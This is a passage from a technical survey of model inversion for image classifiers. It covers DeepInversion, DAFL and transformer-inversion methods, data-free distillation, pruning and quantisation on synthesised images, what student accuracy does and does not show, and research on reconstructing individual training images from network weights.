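The main use of these images is distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to match the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. A student learns little from images that resemble those it has already mastered. Adaptive DeepInversion therefore adds a term that compares the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ for an image with the student's probabilities $p_S$:

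$$R_{\mathrm{compete}}(\hat x) = 1 - \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T, M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_S, M)\big], \qquad M = \tfrac12(p_T + p_S).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ measures how far $p$ is from $q$. Half the sum in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two networks agree. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The classification loss still requires the teacher to assign the target label, so the optimisation favours images that the teacher classifies correctly and the student does not.

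The method alternates between synthesis and distillation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it added a new batch of synthesized images to the student's training set after every 50 distillation steps. Yin and colleagues give the example of the ImageNet class for handheld computers, where the images began to include hands holding the devices as the competition continued.

This evidence suggests that the teacher had learned more about the class than the first images showed. But the method selects images because the current student gets them wrong, regardless of how common such images are in the training data. The resulting pool can therefore cover more of the training distribution but misrepresent how common its parts are.

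### The CIFAR-10 ablation

Yin and colleagues tested the terms by adding them one at a time and training a student from scratch on the resulting images. They measured the student's accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs, where chance is 10%. ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks with 34 and 18 layers, and VGG-11 is an older design with 11 layers.

| Terms used to synthesise the images | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 |
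|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 13.61% | 13.55% | 13.45% |
| With the image prior | 29.98% | 36.59% | 39.67% |
| With statistics matching too | 91.43% | 84.16% | 83.82% |
| With the adaptive term too | 93.26% | 90.78% | 90.36% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 95.42% | 92.34% | 92.34% |

Matching the statistics added 61 percentage points for the ResNet pair, far more than any other term. The classification loss already depended on every layer's weights, so the first row shows how little this optimisation extracts from them without further guidance. A standard ResNet-34 stores only 17,024 of these statistics, a mean and a variance for each of its 8,512 batch-normalised channels, compared with about 21 million parameters.

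The saved statistics help because they are simple measurements of real data. Yin and colleagues replaced the VGG-11 teacher's saved statistics with ones calculated from a few real images, then trained another VGG-11 on the resulting images. Statistics from 100 real images led to 83.64% accuracy, compared with 84.44% for the saved statistics in the same experiment. Statistics from a single image led to 61.78%, compared with 36.59% when the same pair of networks used only the image prior.

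A saved mean of 0.3 for a channel in the twentieth layer still carries no information about images without the weights that compute that channel. The ablation suggests that the useful information about the training distribution is mainly in the saved statistics, and that the weights are needed to turn it into images.

The table does not completely separate the two. The terms were added in a fixed order, so it is unclear how well the statistics would work without the image prior. A trained network also uses its saved batch-normalisation values in ordinary operation, so even the first row probably does not test the weights alone.

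### DAFL and other generators

DAFL trains a generator instead of optimising the images directly. Its images were unrecognisable but good enough to copy a classifier. In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted the generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random vectors into images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They had no real images to train a discriminator, so they used the teacher, the classifier being copied, as a fixed discriminator.

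For a batch of $n$ generated images, let $y_i$ be the teacher's probabilities for image $i$, $t_i$ the class it ranks highest and $f_i$ the features before its final layer. The generator minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{CE}(y_i,t_i) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\lVert f_i\rVert_1 \;-\; \beta H\Big(\frac1n\sum_i y_i\Big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $H$ is an entropy that is largest when all classes are equally common in the batch. The first term asks for images that the teacher classifies confidently, and the second for images that activate its features strongly, as real images tend to. The third prevents the generator from satisfying the others by producing a single class.

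The third term was essential on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A student taught with images from an untrained generator reached 88.01% accuracy. Training the generator with the first term alone lowered this to 78.77%, and using the first two together lowered it to 42.07%. The confidence and class-balance terms together gave 97.25%, and all three terms gave 98.20%, close to the 98.65% the same student reached on real digits. Chen and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on real digits, so their procedure was not entirely data-free.

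MNIST is an easy test, as the result for the untrained generator shows. On CIFAR-10, random noise gave only 14.89% accuracy. DAFL reached 92.22% with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, between DeepInversion's 91.43% and the adaptive variant's 93.26%. The comparison is slightly uneven because DAFL's teacher, at 95.58% accuracy, was a little better than DeepInversion's.

Yin and colleagues compared DAFL's images to "fooling images", in which networks confidently identify objects that people can't see. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DAFL's images still trained a student network for CIFAR-10 better than real photographs of other classes of object, taken from CIFAR-100, which gave an accuracy of 90.65%.

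DAFL copies a classifier's behaviour without matching the saved statistics, which matter more for producing pictures that a person would recognise. Its convolutional generator also helps, probably by acting as an image prior that favours spatially organised patterns.

A trained generator can produce any number of images with little compute, while DeepInversion has to optimise every new batch from noise. But generators are prone to mode collapse, in which they produce a narrow range of outputs. *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) therefore uses ensembles of generators in some experiments. *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) describes these ensembles as having one generator per class, and instead gives a single generator the desired class as an input. Its CIFAR-10 student reached 95.19% accuracy, which is 99.63% of the teacher's. But the generated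 images emphasised class features and did not look natural, which the paper attributes to having no real images as a target.

### Backgrounds, diversity and cost

DeepInversion's images from ImageNet classifiers are far more realistic than DeepDream's, and other classifiers usually classify them correctly. The images still lack much of what the training photographs contained. Yin and colleagues note that objects keep their distinctive details, such as a bear's head or a bird's plumage, while backgrounds are mostly simplified to green for grass or blue for ocean.

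They suggest two causes. The classifier may retain only what helps it choose a label, much as the ideal cat-and-dog classifier ignores uninformative backgrounds. Every image also starts from the same noise distribution, which could lead the optimisation to similar results. They observe that the style of the images changes with the coefficients, so it depends partly on the choices of the person running the method.

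Backgrounds can reappear when they help to predict the label. In *Sparse Model Inversion*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) found a gardener behind a synthesised sunflower, and mountains and a lake behind a bird. They call this "hallucination", but such backgrounds may accurately reflect the training data if, for example, sunflowers often appeared with gardeners. They are poor evidence about backgrounds in general, because the method favours whatever distinguishes one class from another. Hu and colleagues warn that a student network trained on such images can inherit the teacher's reliance on misleading backgrounds.

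The objective partly explains the low diversity. Basic DeepInversion has no term that directly rewards differences between images of the same class. Its variance term pools spatial positions as well as images, so contrast within each image can supply much of the required variance even if the images resemble one another. The adaptive term increases diversity, but it requires training a student network alongside the images.

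The computation is slow because every step passes the whole batch forward and backward through the network. For a 50-layer ResNet, Yin and colleagues needed 2,800 hours of GPU time to synthesise 215,000 images at 224×224 pixels, or about 47 seconds per image. Optimising at 112×112 pixels first, then enlarging the images and refining them, reduced the total to about 260 hours. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of images.

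### Vision transformers and the missing statistics

DeepInversion's statistics term does not apply to networks without batch normalisation, including most vision transformers. The normalisation these transformers use, like that in most language models, saves no averages of the training data, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Patch Similarity Aware Data-Free Quantization for Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and represents each as a vector. Each attention head then combines information across patches using an attention map, which specifies how much every patch contributes to every other.

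One response is to leave the statistics term out. Hu and colleagues inverted DeiT, a family of vision transformers, using only the classification loss and total variation. The images contained recognisable objects surrounded by noise. Patches that the researchers identified as foreground reduced the classification loss from 10.78 to 0.12, while background patches reduced it only to 10.69. Hu and colleagues therefore discard the patches that receive the least attention early in the optimisation, which makes it up to 3.79 times as fast.

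Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, argue that the discarded patches can still be useful. When they kept only the top of an image, or only patches with low attention, and continued the optimisation, features of the target class eventually appeared in those patches too. In one example, parts of a bee emerged in patches that had shown nothing recognisable halfway through. An object's location in such an image therefore depends partly on when the optimisation stops and which patches it includes, which makes it weak evidence of how the training photographs were composed.

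Their own method removes the most important patches at intervals, saves them as a partial image and continues optimising the rest. One run yields several partial images, and the method can be about ten times as fast as inverting the full image. Standard inversion of 128 images took about an hour on one GPU with the largest DeiT they used. The teacher classified nearly all of those images with confidence close to 1, while its confidence on real images varied much more. Its confidence on the partial images had a spread closer to that on real images.

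A student's accuracy is even weaker evidence of recovery in Heo and Choi's experiments, because their students had already been trained on ImageNet, whereas those in the DeepInversion experiments on CIFAR-10 started with random weights. One of Heo and Choi's students reached more than 92% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on 32 synthesised images, but most of its visual knowledge must have come from the earlier training.

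Other researchers replace the saved statistics with a general property of how transformers process photographs. Li and colleagues noticed that random noise makes the vectors for all patches similar, whereas a photograph produces some similar pairs and some dissimilar ones because it has a foreground and a background. For patch vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$ at the output of an attention layer, they calculate the cosine similarity

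$$\Gamma_{ij} = \frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

estimate the distribution of these values over all pairs, and adjust the image to increase the distribution's entropy at every layer. They call this a relative target. It specifies a direction away from noise, but no particular value measured on the training data.

*MimiQ* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares attention heads instead of patches. For a real photograph, most heads produce attention maps that show the same object, although some highlight the object and others its surroundings. The maps lack this agreement for images synthesised with only a classification loss and total variation. MimiQ adds a term that rewards structural similarity between the heads' maps and counts an inverted map as similar.

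Choi and colleagues tested the idea before building the method. They sorted ordinary synthesised images by how well the heads agreed, then trained quantised networks, which store and compute numbers with fewer bits, on different groups. Images with high agreement consistently produced more accurate networks than those with low agreement. The test supports head agreement as a sign of a useful image, but it does not show that such images are closer to the training distribution.

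The most recent work, *Calibrate in Context* (Hua, Lin and colleagues, 2026), builds on the same term and inverts transformers with 12 blocks of layers in stages. It applies the network's final classifier to the output of the fourth block and optimises the images for 167 steps, then uses eight blocks for another 167 steps and all 12 for the last 166. This takes about two-thirds as many block evaluations as 500 steps through the full network. Networks quantised with these images were also slightly more accurate, by about 1 percentage point for a small DeiT. With a pool of 256 images, synthesis and quantisation together took about 26 minutes on one GPU.

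Patch diversity and head agreement work much like image priors, except that they constrain activations instead of pixels. Researchers found both by looking at how networks respond to real photographs. Their targets would be the same whether a network was trained on birds or cars. Unlike batch-normalisation statistics, then, they cannot provide a record of a particular training set, and any information specific to that set has to come from the weights.

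Some methods restore the record by measuring it. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, run real images through CLIP's image transformer and save the mean and standard deviation of the inputs to each block. They later invert the network one block at a time, starting from the output. For block $l$, with function $g_l$, they seek inputs $o_i$ that minimise

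$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma)\big) + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_{\mathrm{MSE}}\big(g_l(o_i),\,t_i\big).$$

The first part of the loss keeps the inputs' statistics $\hat\mu,\hat\sigma$ close to the saved values $\mu,\sigma$. The second is the mean squared error between the block's outputs and the targets $t_i$ found for the block above. A short optimisation through the whole network then corrects the accumulated errors. Working block by block gives this optimisation a good starting point, so it needs fewer computationally intensive full passes.

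Tong and colleagues also save information about each class, because many different feature vectors at the end of the network give a low classification loss for the same class. They found that synthesised images tend to have features unlike those of real ones. They therefore fit a Gaussian distribution to the real features of each class and draw the targets for inversion from it, using a small additional network to filter out implausible draws.

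*InvCoSS* (2025) does something similar for medical images. After training, it passes the entire dataset through the transformer once and records the mean and variance of each value at each patch position. This is much more detailed than batch normalisation, which averages over positions. In a transformer with 196 patches and 768 values per patch, each block would have 150,528 saved means, as many as there are colour values in a 224×224 image.

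Tong and colleagues describe their approach as compatible with data-free learning because the saved statistics are highly compressed and the original images are no longer needed. That description is reasonable for a developer who expects to lose access to the data and can save the statistics beforehand. Someone who downloads a transformer without these statistics cannot calculate them from the weights.

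## Distilling, pruning and quantizing networks with synthesised inputs

Engineers judge synthesised images mostly by the networks they can build with them, and data-free methods now produce accurate students and compressed networks. However, when a student trained only on synthesised images does well on real photographs, this doesn't show that the images resemble the training data, because students can also learn well from images not derived from that data.

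### What each task needs from data

Distillation needs inputs on which to match the student's output probabilities to the teacher's. These inputs need no labels, because the teacher's probabilities serve as targets. Engineers usually divide both networks' logits by a number greater than 1, called the temperature, before applying the softmax, which makes small probabilities larger and easier to match. With logits of $(5, 1, 0)$, a temperature of 3 raises the second class from about 2% to 18%. The student then learns the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes as well as its top class.

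Pruning removes weights, or whole filters, that contribute little to the outputs. It can use data twice. One way to estimate a filter's importance is to approximate how the loss would change if all the filter's weights $w_i$ became zero:

$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

The derivatives depend on the images, so a filter that responds to fur looks dispensable if no image contains fur. After pruning, engineers fine-tune the remaining weights to restore accuracy, which also requires images.

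Quantisation replaces precise numbers with a small set of integers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks*, write the conversion of a value $x$ and the approximate recovery of it as

$$x_{\mathrm{int}} = \operatorname{clamp}\big(\operatorname{round}(x/s) + z,\; n,\; p\big), \qquad \hat x = s\,(x_{\mathrm{int}} - z),$$

where $s$ is the step size, $z$ an integer offset, and $n$ and $p$ the smallest and largest integers available. Four bits give 16 levels. If a layer's activations run from 0 to 6, the step is 0.4 and an activation of 2.5 becomes 2.4. If a single activation of 30 stretches the range, the step grows to 2 and the same activation becomes 2. Keeping the narrow range would instead clip the 30 to 6. The better choice depends on how often large activations occur. Anyone can read the range of the weights from the file, but finding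 the range of the activations requires running the network on inputs.

The best way to round the weights also depends on the inputs. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each with a weight of 0.4, and the weights must be rounded to whole numbers. If both inputs are usually 1, the correct output is 0.8, and weights of 1 and 0 come closer than two zeros. If the inputs are usually 1 and −1, the correct output is 0, which two zeros give exactly. Calibration images therefore have to activate the right channels together, as well as by the right amounts.

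Post-training quantisation uses a small calibration set to make these choices. Quantisation-aware training also retrains the weights, usually on a large dataset, though Liu and colleagues note that the distinction between the two methods is fading.

### Distillation and pruning on ImageNet

Yin and colleagues used DeepInversion to synthesise 140,000 images from a 50-layer ResNet with 77.26% accuracy on ImageNet. They then trained a student network of the same design from random weights, only on these images, with a technique called mixup that blends pairs of images. After 250 passes through the images, the student reached 73.8% accuracy on real photographs.

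They gave no real-image result for that schedule, but they did for a shorter one with 90 passes and no mixup. In the same paper, they pruned a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy and fine-tuned it on images from several sources, again using the original network as teacher. All accuracies below are on ImageNet photographs.

| Source of images | Distillation, 90 passes | 20% of filters removed | 50% of filters removed |
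|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| MS COCO | 72.3% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | – | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| BigGAN | 64.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| DeepInversion | 68.0% | 72.0% | 55.9% |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | – | 73.3% | 60.7% |

Without fine-tuning, the networks' accuracy fell to 16.6% when 20% of their filters were pruned and to 1.9% when half were pruned. Fine-tuning on synthesised images recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the gap to fine-tuning on real images was much smaller under light pruning.

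MS COCO, a collection of 127,000 photographs of everyday scenes, beat the synthesised images in every column, even though DeepInversion supplied more images for each task. This suggests that ordinary photographs contain useful variety that the synthesised images lack, even when nobody chose the photographs to match the training set. However, MS COCO and the training set share many kinds of object. Adaptive DeepInversion beat PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs, but with about 190,000 images to PASCAL VOC's 9,900.

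The BigGAN results make it harder to infer that synthesised images resemble the training data because they are useful. BigGAN learned from real ImageNet photographs, and its images score 178 on the Inception Score, a common measure of quality and variety, compared with 60.6 for DeepInversion's. Yet in distillation, BigGAN's images produced a worse student than DeepInversion's, even though there were more of them. In pruning, BigGAN's images gave better results, so usefulness also depends on the task.

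Pruning is also an easier test than distillation from scratch, because the pruned network keeps many of the teacher's weights. In *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, Tripurwar, Maurya and Dishant (2025) removed the smallest 75% of the weights, a step that requires no data, from networks trained on CIFAR-10. This lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.28% to 73.29%, and fine-tuning on only 1,024 DeepInversion images raised it to 93.10%. They froze the student's batch-normalisation statistics so that the synthesised images would not alter them. The recovered network thus contained a quarter of the original weights and all of the saved statistics, and it is unclear how much the images contributed. Tripurwar and colleagues did not try noise or unrelated pictures in their place. They describe the images as dream-like textures and conclude that distillation does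 not strictly need photorealism.

### Quantisation from saved statistics

ZeroQ, from 2020, synthesises images that match the saved batch-normalisation statistics, as DeepInversion does, and calibrates the quantised network on them. Yin and colleagues report that several networks quantised this way lost less than 0.2% in accuracy. GDFQ, from the same year, addresses the objection that ZeroQ ignores the classes by training a generator with a classification loss as well as the statistics term. Genie, from 2023, optimises the generator and its input vectors together.

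Hoang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization*, begin with images made in Genie's way and then ask which changes would help the quantised network most. They measure error by comparing each layer's output in the original network, with weights $\theta$, and in the quantised one, with weights $\theta_Q$:

$$L_R(X) = \tfrac12\sum_{x\in X}\sum_l \big\lVert f_l(x;\theta) - f_l(x;\theta_Q)\big\rVert^2 .$$

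Let $g_{\mathrm{syn}}$ be the gradient of this error with respect to $\theta_Q$ on synthesised images, and $g_{\mathrm{real}}$ the gradient on real ones. One calibration step of size $\alpha$ on the synthesised images changes the error on real images by approximately

$$-\alpha\, g_{\mathrm{syn}}^{\top}\, g_{\mathrm{real}} .$$

A set of images is useful for that step if its gradient points in much the same direction as the real one. The expression doesn't require the images to look like photographs or to be as common as the photographs they replace. Hoang and colleagues also show that, under simplifying assumptions, aligning the gradients reduces sharpness, which is how much the error rises under the worst small change to the weights. Less sharp solutions often work better on new data.

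The method can't compute the real gradient without real images, so it uses a substitute. For each synthesised image, it finds the nearby image whose gradient differs most, then adjusts the synthesised image to reduce the difference. Another term keeps the gradients of different images from pointing in the same direction, so that the set stays varied. To save time, the method computes these gradients only for the last layer. It then calibrates the network on the finished images, learning whether to round each weight up or down.

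Most of the accuracy still comes from the saved statistics. With 1,024 images and a ResNet-18 quantised to 2 bits, accuracy was 53.74% without gradient matching and 54.51% with it.

### Quantising transformers with a few hundred images

The early methods worked much less well on transformers without batch normalisation. In figures collected by Hua and colleagues, a small DeiT quantized to 4 bits with GDFQ had 22.12% accuracy, against 79.72% at full precision. Their own method reaches 68.91% with 1,000 images and 68.20% with 256. It generates the images by staged inversion, and much of the rest of the gain comes from using them better.

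After synthesis, the method chooses a step size and offset for each set of activations. It starts with values that keep the rounding error small, then goes through the network block by block and tries up to nine nearby combinations at each point. The usual test would be the error that a combination introduces locally. Hua and colleagues also take account of the error $b$ that has already built up within the block. If a combination adds error $e$, the total is

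$$\lVert e + b\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 + 2\,e^{\top}b + \lVert b\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.3. Adding −0.2 has a larger local error than adding 0.1, but it leaves a total of 0.1 instead of 0.4. On the same 256 images, this calibration raised the small DeiT's accuracy from 66.93% to 68.20%. The last stage trains the quantised network for 12,474 steps to match the original's outputs and the outputs of its attention heads.

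The table shows both methods' ImageNet accuracies with about 1,000 synthesised images and the same number of bits for weights and activations. MobileNetV2 is a compact convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer that computes attention within local windows. The first three rows come from Hoang and colleagues, who kept the first and last layers at 8 bits, and the other rows come from Hua and colleagues.

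| Network | Full precision | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.01% | 69.72% | 67.10% | 54.51% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.63% | 75.70% | 72.62% | 57.55% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.20% | 68.54% | 56.02% | 13.01% |
| DeiT, small | 79.72% | 68.91% | 31.68% | – |
| ViT, small | 81.38% | 67.89% | 15.37% | – |
| Swin, tiny | 80.92% | 74.98% | 54.16% | – |

At 8 bits the three transformers lose less than 1 percentage point. These losses combine the effects of using fewer bits and lacking real data. Separating the two would require a comparison with real calibration images, which Hua and colleagues do not provide. They also used ImageNet's validation photographs while developing the method, although its advantage over MimiQ persisted on a separate set of test photographs.

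Hoang and colleagues calibrated a ResNet-18 on 256 random real images and got 53.64% accuracy. They do not state the bit width, but the result is in line with their 2-bit experiments, where 256 synthesised images gave 51.25%, 512 gave 53.19% and 1,024 gave 54.51%. If the settings were the same, it took between two and four times as many synthesised images to match the real ones.

Hua and colleagues' tests of MimiQ show how much final accuracy can depend on things other than the images. Both of their long runs used 10,000 synthesised images, but one used a much higher learning rate for the quantiser's step sizes. The higher rate raised accuracy from 62.31% to 67.57% for the small DeiT and from 51.49% to 62.40% for the small ViT, without making the images any more like the training data.

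### Learning from shaders, shapes and a single picture

Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether images must resemble the training data to be useful for distillation by using images that clearly don't. Their teacher was a ResNet-50 with 95.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 students from random weights on up to 50,000 images from each of many sources. One source was a collection of 1,089 OpenGL shaders, which are short graphics programs, here used to draw abstract patterns. Another was a program that scatters plain coloured circles, squares and triangles.

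| Images used for distillation | Student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 95.98% |
| Shader patterns | 94.02% |
| Photographs of food | 93.24% |
| Random shapes | 92.08% |
| Random noise | 69.24% |
| Photographs of pets | 30.85% |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.39% |

The shader images contain no cats or lorries, yet the student trained on them came within 2 percentage points of the one trained on real CIFAR-10 images. In a separate comparison, with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, shaders gave 93.79%, slightly more than Adaptive DeepInversion or DAFL's unrecognisable images had with the same architectures. The training procedures differed, so the ranking means little. But a student can clearly reach an accuracy in the low nineties on CIFAR-10 without any information being recovered about what CIFAR-10 looks like.

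The student learned far less from aircraft photographs, at the bottom of the table, than from noise, even though the photographs are real images and aeroplanes are one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. This is probably because the teacher put nearly all of them in the same class, so the student learned little about the other nine. When Frank and Davis made small adversarial changes to the photographs that moved them across the teacher's class boundaries, the student's accuracy rose from 11.39% to 88.14%.

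They conclude that a good transfer set makes the teacher predict every class about equally often and covers as much of each class's region as possible, including the boundaries. Variety can come from altering the images as well as from their source. Without mixup or any other alteration, shader images gave only 31.84%.

The teacher helped select the shader images, because Frank and Davis balanced the set according to its predictions. Shaders also did less well on harder tasks. They gave 69.21%, against 89.62% for the original photographs, with a teacher that distinguishes aircraft models, and 26.02% against 84.90% with a small vision transformer trained to recognise pet breeds. Tripling the training time added more than 7 points in the pet case, but the gap remained very large.

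Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, used only one picture. They cut it into patches, altered the patches heavily and trained a student network on a teacher's responses to them. The student exceeded 69% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, almost none of which appear in the picture.

In *IDeaL*, Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026) distilled four vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet, into one student. They started with images of random overlapping shapes, known as dead leaves, and adjusted the pixels so that the patches within an image, and the images within a batch, produced dissimilar features in all four teachers. The objective uses no class labels or saved statistics. They say explicitly that the images are not meant to recover the training set or look realistic.

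With a million images, the student reached 22.6% accuracy on ImageNet when distilled on noise, 66.9% on dead leaves, 78.2% on the optimised images and 83.2% on real photographs. These figures come from training a linear classifier on the student's frozen features, so they partly reflect the labelled photographs used for that step. With only 1,000 images, the optimised images did better than real ImageNet photographs (74.1% against 72.6%), which suggests that a small set of images designed to be varied can train a student better than a sample of the same size from the true distribution.

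### What a student's accuracy measures

Chen and colleagues drew the opposite inference from DAFL. A student taught with digits from another handwriting dataset, USPS, reached only 94.56% on MNIST, well below the one taught with DAFL's images. They took this as a sign that their generator imitated the training distribution better. They also argued that matching a student trained on the original data would require a dataset with the same distribution. Frank and Davis's results contradict that. For a teacher trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, a student reached 98.45% with shaders and 98.60% with the original images. For the pet classifier based on a ResNet-50, a student reached 90.65% with ImageNet photographs of the same breeds and only 86.80% with the original training photographs, probably because there were about 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 3,600 original ones.

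*ZOPGA-KD* (2026), which describes how to distil a teacher using only its logits, still states that synthetic data should closely approximate the original distribution. This is sensible practical advice, since a student usually learns more per image from the original data. But distillation can work without a close match, so its success does not show that the synthetic data resembles the original.

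A linear classifier can be distilled exactly using only random noise. Suppose the teacher's logits are $Wx$, where $x$ has $d$ values. Its probabilities on any $d$ linearly independent inputs determine the differences between the rows of $W$, and therefore its probabilities on every other input. Any $d$ random noise inputs are almost surely linearly independent. A linear student that matches the teacher on them will therefore match it on every photograph and have the same accuracy, although the noise contains no information about the photographs. Deep networks are not linear, and noise activates too little of what they have learned, but richer patterns can work almost as well for them as noise does for a linear classifier.

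In all these cases, the student's knowledge of the classes comes from the teacher's responses. A shader pattern contains no cats, but the network that assigns probabilities to it learned from photographs of cats. Good accuracy on real photographs therefore shows that the inputs elicited enough of the teacher's behaviour for the student to generalise. In quantisation, it shows that the inputs produced activations and errors similar enough to those from real photographs to set the ranges and adjust the weights.

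Comparing results under a fixed procedure can reveal more. The rise from 66.9% to 78.2% in Yavuz and colleagues' experiment shows that optimising the images against the teachers added something useful to them, though this may be information about how the teachers process images rather than about the photographs they learned from.

Poor accuracy is not a reliable sign of failed recovery either. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 student learned almost nothing from noise. Frank and Davis's learned far more, probably because they balanced the predicted classes and heavily altered the images during training.

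## Reconstructing individual training examples from weights

Synthesised images can resemble a class or help train another network without being copies of particular training photographs. But researchers have recovered recognisable copies of training photographs from the weights of some small classifiers. They use an equation that relates the final weights to individual training examples. The equation often has many solutions besides the actual training examples, so recovery also depends on knowing something about the data beforehand.

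### The limit of training

Each gradient step adds an outer product to a layer's weights, and after many steps the sum is very hard to separate into its terms. But the weights that training approaches in the long run can have a simpler form. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved a theorem about this limit. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues turned the theorem into a reconstruction method in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022).

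The theorem concerns a classifier with a single output $\Phi(\theta;x)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of weights. Each training example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The network classifies the example correctly when $q_i = y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)$ is positive. Training minimises the sum over the examples of the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-q_i})$, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes.

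The network must use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and it must be homogeneous. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. A fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms has this property because each layer contributes one factor of $\alpha$. Biases in the first layer preserve this property, but skip connections, which carry values past a layer, and biases in later layers generally break it. The theorem also assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

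Suppose the loss falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is on the correct side. Scaling up the weights then increases every $q_i$ and lowers the loss further, so the weights grow forever. Their direction, $\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$, does converge. The theorem identifies the limit as the direction of a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i .$$

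This problem asks for the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with an output of at least 1 in size. The KKT conditions hold at an optimum of such a problem, though they can also hold elsewhere. Besides the constraints themselves, they require multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i), \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \text{ whenever } y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i) > 1 .$$

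The weights are therefore a weighted sum of the network's gradients at the training examples. Only examples on the margin, where $y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)$ is exactly 1, can contribute to the sum.

The other examples drop out because of the logistic loss. Each example's contribution to an update includes the factor $1/(1+e^{q_i})$, which is about 22,000 times smaller at $q_i = 20$ than at $q_i = 10$. As the weights grow, the gaps between the examples' $q_i$ widen, and the least confidently classified examples come to dominate the updates.

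### Turning the equation into a search

Anyone with the network knows $\theta$ and can compute the gradient at any input. Haim and colleagues treat the examples and multipliers as unknowns and minimise

$$\alpha_1\Big\lVert\theta-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i y_i\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)\Big\rVert^2 + \alpha_2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(-\lambda_i,0) + \alpha_3 L_{\mathrm{prior}} .$$

The first term measures how badly the candidates violate the equation, and the second penalises negative multipliers. The prior penalises pixel values outside the valid range. The attacker needs only an upper bound on the number of training examples $n$, because surplus candidates can duplicate others or have a multiplier of zero. The attacker assigns each label to half the candidates. The loss omits the condition that margin examples have an output of 1, because training determines only the direction of the weights and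 the attacker doesn't know the right scale.

In the main experiments, each network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 500 images. One network distinguished animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, and another distinguished odd from even digits in MNIST. Training started from unusually small first-layer weights and ran for a million steps, each using all 500 images. Accuracy on new images was 77.6% for the CIFAR-10 network and 88.0% for the MNIST network.

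For the CIFAR-10 network, the equation has about 4.07 million components, one for each parameter, while using 1,000 candidate images gives about 3.07 million unknowns. Haim and colleagues give this kind of count as an intuitive reason to expect that there is enough information for recovery.

The 45 best reconstructions from each network closely resemble particular training images, with some noise. When the researchers maximised or minimised the output of the same networks, as in ordinary model inversion, they got blurry averages of each class. They also looked for training images directly in the 1,000 first-layer weight vectors and found no more than three or four resemblances.

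The good reconstructions were of examples on the margin, as the theory predicts. The method also worked on a network with biases in all its hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover, but Haim and colleagues could not get it to work on convolutional networks.

An attacker would have a harder task than these pictures suggest. The researchers ran the search 100 times with different settings, which gave 100,000 candidates per network, many of them noise. They found the good ones by comparing the candidates with the real training images, then averaged the closest matches. An attacker without the training set would need another way to recognise a genuine example.

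### More classes and more data

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) extended the method to many classes in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* by replacing $y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)$ with the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, also from 2023, they tried a larger training set and a much wider network as well.

The table gives their results for networks with two hidden layers. They counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity to a training image, a score that is 1 for identical images, was above 0.4. They chose this threshold by eye.

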